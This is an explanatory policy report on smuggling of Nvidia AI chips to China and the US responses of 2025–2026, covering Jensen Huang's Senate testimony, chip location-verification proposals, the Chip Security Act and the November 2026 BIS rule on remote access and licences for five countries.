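Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China.

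Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about diversion. Huang replied that he had sincerely believed at the time that Megaspeed had not sent chips to China. Nvidia still had no proof that Megaspeed had done so but was investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang also said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

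The old denial was broader than that defence, because it covered diversion in general and not only what Nvidia believed about its own customers. The denial was hard to justify even in early 2025, when Singapore had already charged three men over servers sent to Malaysia and newspapers had published detailed accounts of the trade. Nvidia had its own grounds for suspicion by June 2025, when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. Mollman reported that Huang told the senators Megaspeed had seemed not to want Nvidia "to look at some of the boxes" during inspections.

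Huang's admission is credible because it was against Nvidia's interest, and it makes an estimate near zero very hard to defend. But he didn't give the number of chips, so his testimony doesn't help to choose between the estimates of 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

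## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 to control the chip or the seller instead of the country

The main alternative to licensing every buyer in a country is to find the chips that have moved and punish the companies responsible. A Malaysian university would then only need to show that its server was still in Malaysia. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress and researchers proposed checking where chips are after delivery and holding sellers more responsible for what happens to them. The best-known proposal, the Chip Security Act, was close to becoming law in December 2026.

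### How a fast reply limits a chip's distance

Location verification usually works by timing a message. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip combines the number with a secret key it stores and returns the result. The server checks that the reply came from the right chip and measures how long it took.

No signal travels faster than light, and this one has to cover the distance twice. If the reply arrives after a time t, the chip can be no farther away than:

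maximum distance = c × t ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, and a reply from there would take more than 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A chip that answers a server in Johor within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in Shenzhen.

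On real networks, the limit is much larger than the chip's true distance because light travels through optical fibre at only about two-thirds of its full speed, cables seldom run straight, routers queue messages, and the chip takes time to compute its answer. A chip 300 kilometres away might take 10 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that it was within 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must lie inside the circle around each one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests also checking the result against internet providers' maps of their networks.

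*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a dishonest operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A quick reply therefore proves that a chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen can hide its location but can't easily make it appear to be in Johor.

That protection weakens if the server assumes that signals travel at ordinary fibre speed. A 10-millisecond reply would then seem to put the chip within 1,000 kilometres, but a radio link at nearly the speed of light could reach a chip 1,500 kilometres away in that time. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that smugglers could exploit this assumption with private high-speed lines, or take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

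The method needs to be most precise near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a chip has to answer a server in Hanoi in under a millisecond to rule out a location across the border. In tests on rented chips, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* placed a B200 within 79 kilometres, which would be precise enough for Hanoi. It placed an older V100 only within 298 kilometres, because the nearest reliable landmark was farther away. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend many landmark servers around the countries where diversion is most likely.

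### Making sure the right chip replies

A smuggler could leave a decoy in Malaysia to answer the server while the real chip runs in China. The secret key is meant to prevent this, but Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key with an ion beam or a laser microscope. Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand such attacks.

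One proposal would identify each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. A program makes the chip's processing units all try to update a shared counter at once, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. Before a sale, the manufacturer would record the results for many random starting numbers. To check a chip later, a server would pick one of these numbers that it had not used before, so that a decoy could not replay an old answer.

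Tee and Happel tested this on 24 H200s. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better match from two runs was always right. But a working system would have to tell apart perhaps millions of chips, after years of heat and wear. Each run also took about 2.9 seconds, much longer than the delays that reveal location. If a smuggler overclocked a chip to finish 1 per cent sooner, the 29 milliseconds saved would give a signal time to travel 4,350 kilometres and back.

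Stored keys are therefore the more practical choice for now. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 5,000 chips would need to repeat the laboratory work 5,000 times. A government laboratory might do this for some of the chips, but most of the traders in the smuggling cases had far fewer resources.

A larger gap is that a chip cannot reply until it is installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method would miss diversion during shipping or storage. The replica servers that allegedly fooled Super Micro's auditors could not have answered a landmark server, but a real server still in its box could not answer either, so a missing reply would not prove diversion. Officials would have to set a deadline for delivered chips to come online, or a smuggler could claim indefinitely that the chips were still in the warehouse.

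### Nvidia's optional software

Engineers have tried a basic version of the timing method on the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. In late 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing its own version, which measures delays between chips and Nvidia's servers and would start with Blackwell chips. The software can show which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

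Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explained that Nvidia presented the location-tracking software mainly as a tool for managing data centres, and that customers can choose whether to use it. In December 2026, Jensen Huang told senators that the company had deployed the technology, now called Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

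Smugglers have no reason to install the reporting software. Nvidia could ask a buyer it suspects to switch it on, and an honest company could use it to notice that servers had gone missing. But as long as many honest buyers also go without it, a missing report gives little cause for suspicion. A legal duty to report would make a missing report much more suspicious.

Cost is a weak argument against such a duty. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the software would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The servers in the Super Micro case alone cost 200 times the higher annual figure.

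### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the US Senate on 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version a week later. Its cosponsors include Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed computer chips during an earlier career in science.

The original US House text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip, using techniques that were already feasible. A company with an export licence or other authorisation would also have to tell BIS if it received credible information that a chip had moved, reached the wrong user or been tampered with.

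Later drafts gave the department more choice. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, listed timed replies as one way to comply, along with periodic audits at the buyer's site and certificates from American companies that kept continuous control of their chips. In August the US House of Representatives (2025) printed an amendment that extended the deadline to one year.

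The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act*, a wtfvote.us page that tracks the legislation. This version required "reliable verification" of whether a chip had gone to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable".

The flexibility makes sense for a company like Microsoft, which runs its own data centres abroad and can count its chips. It is riskier when the chips go to a small reseller's customers. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, noticed in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but not random ones, and that the department could choose audits instead of timed replies. An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, as the alleged conspirators in the Super Micro case did.

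The bill advanced as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes, but this did not guarantee that it would become law. With White House support, Nvidia had led a lobbying effort that removed another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

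This time the Megaspeed scandal weakened Nvidia's position. Shortly before Huang's hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills in the defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. On 9 December The Business Times expected Congress to pass the bill within days.

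### Is tracking feasible, and is it safe?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that when he spoke privately with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

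Foster, who supports the bill, has nothing in writing from Nvidia, and the company did not respond to the magazine. But Nvidia's software already estimates where chips are, so it would be hard to argue that a basic check is infeasible. The association has a better case if tracking must withstand determined attackers. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* describes its own method as "not tamper-proof". Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check is still worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive.

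The other main objection is that a feature allowing the US government to locate a chip might also let someone disable it or spy on its owner. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any and argued that deliberate back doors or remote off-switches would help hackers. When it announced its location software, it again assured customers that its chips "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

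Supporters answer that a timed reply cannot turn anything off. *5G CATS* (2026) observes that such schemes only report whether a chip is inside the permitted area, and leave enforcement to the exporter, a regulator or inspectors. The chip accepts a random number and returns a signed answer, which doesn't require access to a customer's data or models.

This is a good answer for the narrow design, but buyers have reason to fear that officials will later ask for more. Foster's first plan in 2025 also called for rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*. *5G CATS* itself proposes hardware that would enforce location limits automatically. Nvidia's management software monitors power use and how busy the chips are, information that a data centre in Johor might not want to share with an American company. A law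 could ease these worries by requiring reports of only the chip's identity and location and leaving the rest optional.

China would probably object even to the narrow version. In July 2026 its embassy in Washington condemned the plan to put the three export-control bills in the defence bill, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The statement did not mention back doors. Trust matters more to partner states than Beijing's approval, because they would be accepting a permanent check by a foreign government or manufacturer, although their honest companies could keep buying without waiting for a licence.

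### What sellers must know about their buyers

In May 2025 Huang dismissed the idea of diversion partly by pointing out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). The article argues that Nvidia built its business on selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up.

Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller planned to divert them. A company must ask questions when there are warning signs and may not deliberately avoid the answers. But the first suspicious buyer may be several sales away from the manufacturer. A reseller that diverts chips is also liable under American law, but punishing one in Malaysia may require extradition.

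The bill's reporting duty would help only in part, because the 2025 drafts placed it on companies that had received a licence or other authorisation. Until November 2026 most sales to Malaysia needed no licence, so many of the sellers closest to the smuggling might have had no duty to report. A licence requirement would extend the duty to them.

Avellar and Grunewald also recommend stricter checks before the sale. Exporters would use specialised databases to search company filings for links between a buyer and restricted organisations, then compare the buyer's stated use for the chips with its actual business. A property company ordering AI servers, as in the Florida case, should fail that comparison. These checks are much less effective against real cloud companies that divert part of what they buy.

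Independent auditors could then check whether exporters had done the work. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors and would need to design one carefully. If exporters choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose customers. BIS would need to recheck some audits itself and be ready to withdraw accreditation.

Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee to oversee export controls. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That is true because the trade has so many resellers, but it doesn't excuse failing to question large direct buyers, whose orders are few enough for a manufacturer to examine individually.

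The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay informants a share of the fines that result from their reports. Leaders put three other export-control bills in the House's final defence bill, but not this one. Rewards suit chip smuggling well because a scheme worth hundreds of millions of dollars needs warehouse workers, accountants and freight agents, any of whom may see what an inspector misses. An anonymous tip led to Singapore's charges over the Aperia servers. Rewards would also attract false reports, and BIS would need staff to sort through them.

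### Inspections and random recalls

On-site inspections work well but cost a lot, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and suspicious cases. The Super Micro indictment shows how much an inspector has to check. In addition to the replicas and copied serial-number stickers, it alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to verify the identity of everyone who shows them around, examine labels for tampering and test whether the equipment runs.

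Video inspections are cheaper, but an operator might replace the live video with an AI-generated one. The inspector can make this harder by directing an employee around the building and asking for unexpected actions, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code.

BIS could also ask owners to send in randomly chosen chips for inspection. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each one to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which would check and return it. Data centres already replace faulty chips. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 chips a year, so a few extra removals should cause little disruption.

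A few hundred requests would probably be enough to detect large-scale smuggling, according to the CNAS formula for random checks. However, a smuggler who still controlled a chip might be able to return it before the deadline, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only a few hours. This would be much harder if the smuggler had already sold the chip to a Chinese laboratory.

All these checks need a central register of chips, which BIS lacks, and even a complete register of lawful sites would not reveal hidden ones. Avellar and Grunewald draw a lesson from Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it had concentrated on facility-based checks.

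### Licences or device checks for an agency short of inspectors?

As of July 2026, BIS was struggling to carry out its existing checks because of a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would not fully close the gap. Staffing is particularly weak abroad, where CNAS had found a single export-control officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

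A country licence lets officials in Washington stop a suspicious shipment before it leaves. But their workload grows with legitimate trade, and most applications will come from buyers who don't intend to divert chips. After approving a shipment, officials have to rely on the buyer's reports or send someone to check on the chips.

Device checks automate routine monitoring, so inspectors visit only sites where chips have stopped responding. False alarms could still overwhelm a small agency. If a million chips were due to report every day and one in a thousand failed to do so because of repairs or network faults, BIS would receive 1,000 false alarms a day. It would have to look for patterns, such as several hundred chips at one site that stop reporting in the same week.

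Neither method reliably reveals a hidden Chinese owner, and location checks also miss remote access. A licence can at least require the operator to disclose its customers, but this helps only if officials can check the list.

For physical diversion, device checks would probably make better use of the region's few inspectors. The checks keep working after the sale, and they could help inspectors choose which warehouses to visit. They also leave honest buyers with much less paperwork. But they work only if participation is compulsory and somebody keeps the register. BIS could impose both conditions on large buyers through licences.

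Licence requirements could also take effect sooner than tracking, because BIS could impose them under its existing powers without waiting for Congress to act or for Nvidia to develop the technology. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require tracking, so the requirement might not begin until late 2027. Chips already sold would be harder to cover, since their owners would have to install an update.

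## November 2026: rented computing and licences for five partner countries

A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for two kinds of AI chip sale. The first is a sale to any data centre abroad that supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The second is a sale to almost any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The first requirement covers remote access, which BIS had mostly not regulated for 17 years.

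### Why renting was legal

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud service was not subject to its export regulations. It confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated software similarly. A foreigner's use of a program on an American server did not count as an export, as long as the user could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

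BIS wrote the first opinion more than 13 years before it restricted AI chips. Once the restrictions were in place, the opinion meant that a company in Shanghai that could not import an H100 could rent a thousand of them in Malaysia. Chinese customers included the blacklisted speech-recognition company iFlyTek and the AI developer that took its training data to Malaysia on hard drives. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the smuggling investigations, also supplied Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Rentals leave no customs records, so their total volume is even harder to estimate than that of smuggling.

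The guidance of May 2025 had warned companies that they might need a licence to rent out computing if they knew a Chinese customer was using it to train models for weapons or military intelligence. An operator that knew of no such use could sell unlimited computing time.

Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. He argued that cloud services gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS acted in November.

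BIS therefore used its existing powers over goods. The new rule requires a licence to ship or transfer the chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to serve Chinese companies above a set amount. It does not declare cloud computing an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old opinions without entirely overturning them.

This approach has a gap inside the United States. BIS describes the rule as a control on chips sent to overseas data centres, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in Virginia, since they have not been exported. This is less worrying than renting in Malaysia, because American investigators can demand an American operator's records. Lawler's bill could go further by requiring permission for access itself.

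### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

A Chinese company with data centres abroad could also try to buy the chips through a subsidiary. Such purchases had needed a licence since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary was, but the end of the AI Diffusion Rule left companies unsure whether this still applied. Some of the rule's provisions had repeated or reinforced earlier policy, and Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear which of these remained valid.

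On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the requirement remained in full force, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. It also suggested that Chinese companies might have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, but less than 17 months passed between the release of the Diffusion Rule and the guidance.

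The dispute matters mainly for past sales. A seller that supplied a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore without a licence in 2025 broke the law if the requirement never lapsed, but has a defence if it did lapse or if BIS had made the law too unclear to follow. After the guidance, Chinese companies had a stronger reason to rent computing from somebody else.

### The limit on rented computing power

The November rule applies when a data centre gives companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the limit by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule covers data centres in any foreign country, including close allies such as Germany and Japan.

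The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 standard eight-chip servers. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit. As Nvidia's chips get faster, the limit will cover fewer of them.

This limit is strict by earlier standards. Under the Diffusion Rule, an ordinary buyer in a second-tier country could have ordered more than twice as much computing power every year without a licence. The limit is also far below what a developer needs to train a leading model. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for the most advanced models. But BIS wants to restrict running advanced models too, which takes much less computing power than training them.

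BIS counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit just by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that gives Chinese customers 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 at a linked site in Indonesia therefore needs a licence.

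The limit is harder to apply to unlinked sites. A Chinese developer could try to rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies, 7,000 in all, with every company below the limit. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connecting the sites might make them count as linked data centres. It could work well for running a finished model, since each site can answer different users' questions independently. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use. Morrison Foerster expects the size of the limit and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in companies' comments to BIS.

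### Who has to know, and when

Whether the rule applies depends on what a supplier or operator knows when it ships or transfers the chips. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Because the rule covers indirect access, they also have to look beyond the customer that signs the contract. A Malaysian company that rents 1,000 H100s and passes that access on to a developer in Beijing is supplying computing power to China, even if the company has no Chinese owners.

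The duty continues after the sale. Suppose a data centre in Johor buys 5,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks, loses one of the banks as a customer and offers the use of 1,000 of the chips to a company in Shanghai. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the owner or operator must then get a licence, even though the original sale was lawful and the chips have not moved. This applies even to an operator that bought its servers second-hand.

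US export rules often do not apply to a foreign-made product if American components make up only a small part of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS also ruled out this exception for servers when the supplier knows that the chips will go to a prohibited use. A server maker in Taiwan with that knowledge therefore cannot avoid the rules by building a few American chips into a much more expensive machine.

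BIS will review applications case by case. Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad face a presumption of denial, but a Malaysian operator that wants to rent them the same chips might get a licence. Treating rentals more leniently makes sense if officials can see who the customer is and end the arrangement later. It also gives Chinese companies another reason to prefer renting.

### The exemption for recommender systems

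The data-centre control does not require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption covers a lot of ordinary business, since Chinese shopping and video apps have many users outside China and need computing power near them.

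But the exemption is also the part of the rule that a dishonest customer could most easily abuse. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, recommends videos and develops AI models, and it can use the same chips for both. An operator can count the chips a customer rents much more easily than it can tell what the customer runs on them. If the operator relies on the customer's word, the exemption will be no stronger than the written statements that smugglers signed for Aperia and Super Micro. Regular checks of the customer's software would be better evidence, though honest customers may not want the operator to examine their code.

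The following examples show how this control combines with the country licences. They assume that no other restriction applies, such as a blacklisting.

| Situation | Does it need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian university buys an H100 server for its own research | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American cloud company sends H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia for local customers | No, if the exporter files the required reports |
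| That data centre later rents 1,000 of the H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because it exceeds 12 million TPP |
| A German data centre rents 1,000 H100s to the same developer | Yes, for the same reason |
| A German data centre rents 500 H100s to the developer and has no other Chinese customers or linked sites | No |
| A German data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese online shop to recommend products | No, because of the recommender exemption |

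### Ninety days for existing customers

Many data centre operators had signed contracts with Chinese customers while the old opinions still applied. A data centre that was already supplying more than the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies before the deadline could still miss it if BIS is slow to answer.

BIS can treat a missing licence as a violation for a new sale or a change of use, but for an old contract it threatens to cut off the operator's future supply of chips. The cutoff may be the more effective penalty, because American courts have little reach over a company in Johor, but the company will probably want newer chips within a few years.

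BIS may also have avoided a legal fight. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies. An operator accused of breaking the law before November 2026 could cite BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014, which said that cloud computing was not subject to its rules. Its defence would be weaker if it had known that a customer was doing military work.

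The public can comment until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline. BIS could still change the rule in response, but operators would be unwise to wait and see. The only other grace period the firm mentions is a conditional 30-day allowance for certain shipments already in transit.

### Licences for the five countries

The second part of the rule resembles BIS's July 2025 draft plan for Malaysia and Thailand but adds three countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. The requirement applies even if the supplier does not suspect the buyer or know of any Chinese customer. BIS's stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

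BIS exempts buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the transactions. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft, Amazon and Google can therefore keep sending chips to their data centres in Malaysia without waiting for approval. BIS also avoids reviewing thousands of applications from companies that it can already investigate in the United States.

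The licence requirement puts non-American companies at a disadvantage. A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same industrial park does not, so the Malaysian company may lose customers who need computing power quickly. Companies from allied countries are also affected. A Japanese company can buy H100s for Tokyo without a licence but needs one to install them in Singapore.

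An American headquarters also does not guarantee that a buyer is honest. In the Florida and Gatekeeper cases, the alleged or admitted smugglers used companies in the United States to obtain chips. A future smuggler might set up an American parent company and order servers for a supposed branch in Thailand. The monthly report would at least give BIS a name and an address to check, which it often lacked before, but the report could arrive after the servers had left.

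Malaysia's factories should suffer less than its cloud companies. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, but kept the exception for companies that manufacture advanced computing equipment. That exception should let plants in Johor keep assembling servers for customers elsewhere.

The rule also affects companies that design chips. BIS presumes that an advanced chip falls under the strictest controls unless the factory can show otherwise. The factory now has fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country that needs licences for AI chips. A start-up in Singapore that designs its own processor and has it made in Taiwan may have more trouble proving that the processor falls outside those controls. BIS wants to stop companies in these countries from using foreign factories to obtain advanced chips that they could not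 import freely.

### Why these five countries?

BIS gives the same general reason for all five countries, but the public evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all appear in the criminal cases. A few days after the rule took effect, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, all in these three countries.

The case for requiring a licence for Indonesia is based more on rented computing than on smuggling. Megaspeed allegedly supplied data centres there that appeared to serve Chinese customers, but prosecutors in the main cases have not described Indonesia as a route for smuggled chips. The data-centre control already covers large rentals in every country, so a separate licence for Indonesia makes most sense as a precaution. Smugglers could easily move there from nearby Singapore and Malaysia.

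Brazil's inclusion is the hardest to explain. It is the only Latin American country on the list (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*). It is far from the known smuggling routes and does not appear in the prosecutions or in the shipments that C4ADS found in trade records. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) noted that the rule gives no reason for including Brazil, and suggested that the most likely reason was a project under construction at the port of Pecém, in the north-east. TikTok plans to build a very large data centre there.

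The country licence for Brazil could matter for this project because of the recommender exemption. If ByteDance bought the chips itself, it would need a licence anyway because of its Chinese headquarters. If a Brazilian company bought them and rented them to ByteDance, the new limit on rented computing power would apply. But TikTok depends on recommending videos, so the Brazilian company could argue that its chips were exempt from the data-centre control. As BIS describes the rule, the exemption does not extend to the country licences, so American officials would still see the order before the chips shipped.

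That is a plausible reason for including Brazil, but it is a guess, because BIS has not explained its decision. Officials may instead have secret intelligence about diversion, or expect smugglers to try Brazil as smuggling through Southeast Asia becomes harder. The requirement applies to much more than one project. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warned that it could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer, as well as private data centres that Brazil is encouraging through an investment scheme called Redata. Queiroz also stressed that it was not a general embargo, because the US government can approve the sales.

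India's absence makes the selection look less consistent. C4ADS traced chip shipments to China through Vietnam, Malaysia and India. Buyers in Vietnam and Malaysia now need licences, but most buyers in India still do not. The shipments were small, so they are weak grounds for restricting all of India, but they are more evidence than anyone has published about Brazil.

### Adding countries and punishing governments

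The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. This lets the United States respond quickly if traders move from Malaysia to the Philippines, for example. Listing individual countries offends fewer governments than the Diffusion Rule's worldwide quotas did, but it gives smugglers some time in each new country before officials notice.

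The list also puts pressure on countries that are not on it. A government that wants to stay off it has a reason to watch its importers, which is what BIS hoped for when it proposed a list of diversion hubs in 2007. The 2007 notice set out what BIS would consider. The phrase "higher-than-normal risk" gives governments less guidance on how to avoid being listed, particularly when the public reasons do not explain why Brazil is on the list and India is not.

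The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has threatened to penalise governments that tolerate evasion of the new rule. The possible penalties are import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export-control system. BIS may also blacklist foreign companies and people involved in the evasion, or temporarily ban exports to them.

Import restrictions are the most serious threat because they could affect goods unrelated to AI. The United States is Malaysia's largest export market, so even a small risk of losing access to it could matter more than a delay in buying servers. But the United States has made such threats before and is not known to have carried out those of 2007 and 2010. It would also have to decide what counts as tolerating evasion. Malaysia, for example, has seized servers but lacks a proper list of the companies importing them.

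### Who wrote the rule

The rule came out during a public quarrel between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over suspected chip diversion. Bessent then said publicly that the Treasury, Defense and State departments had all wanted restrictions on Megaspeed but that only Commerce had the power to impose them, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the same week and returned to the post later that month.

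BIS released the rule on 16 November. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's foreign-policy and security staff. (The administration officially uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The agency may have wanted to give others the credit or to show companies whom to blame, but its own officials now have to process the applications and answer the legal questions.

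Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. He left for Asia the day BIS released the rule and was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, noted that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before such meetings. It also described the Commerce Department as scrambling to show it was cracking down after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

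The scandal probably affected the timing more than the basic idea. In August, three months before the quarrel became public, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described plans for a reduced version of the Diffusion Rule, which officials might share with industry as early as September. Lawyers had expected some of the November provisions, though Morrison Foerster writes that others were a surprise. The public record does not show which provisions the Treasury and the National Security Council added.

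BIS made the 132-page rule effective before asking for public comments. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Officials had worked on the subject for months, so it is fair to ask why they could not have consulted affected companies and countries. Their best answer would be that advance notice encourages stockpiling, as it may have done before the Diffusion Rule's quotas were due to start.

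John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it an important step and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

### Selling to China while restricting partners

However, BIS has been willing since January 2026 to consider direct sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. On 20 November, Bessent said that no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips to China were needed, according to Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). His department's new rule, which had taken effect the day before, requires a Malaysian university to get a licence for the same chips.

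A partner state could reasonably ask why it should accept more paperwork to keep H200s away from China when Washington may approve selling them there directly. Brazil has more reason to ask, because it has no public record of diverting them. Nvidia, an American company, also earns money from direct sales to China, while a Malaysian data centre may lose its customer.

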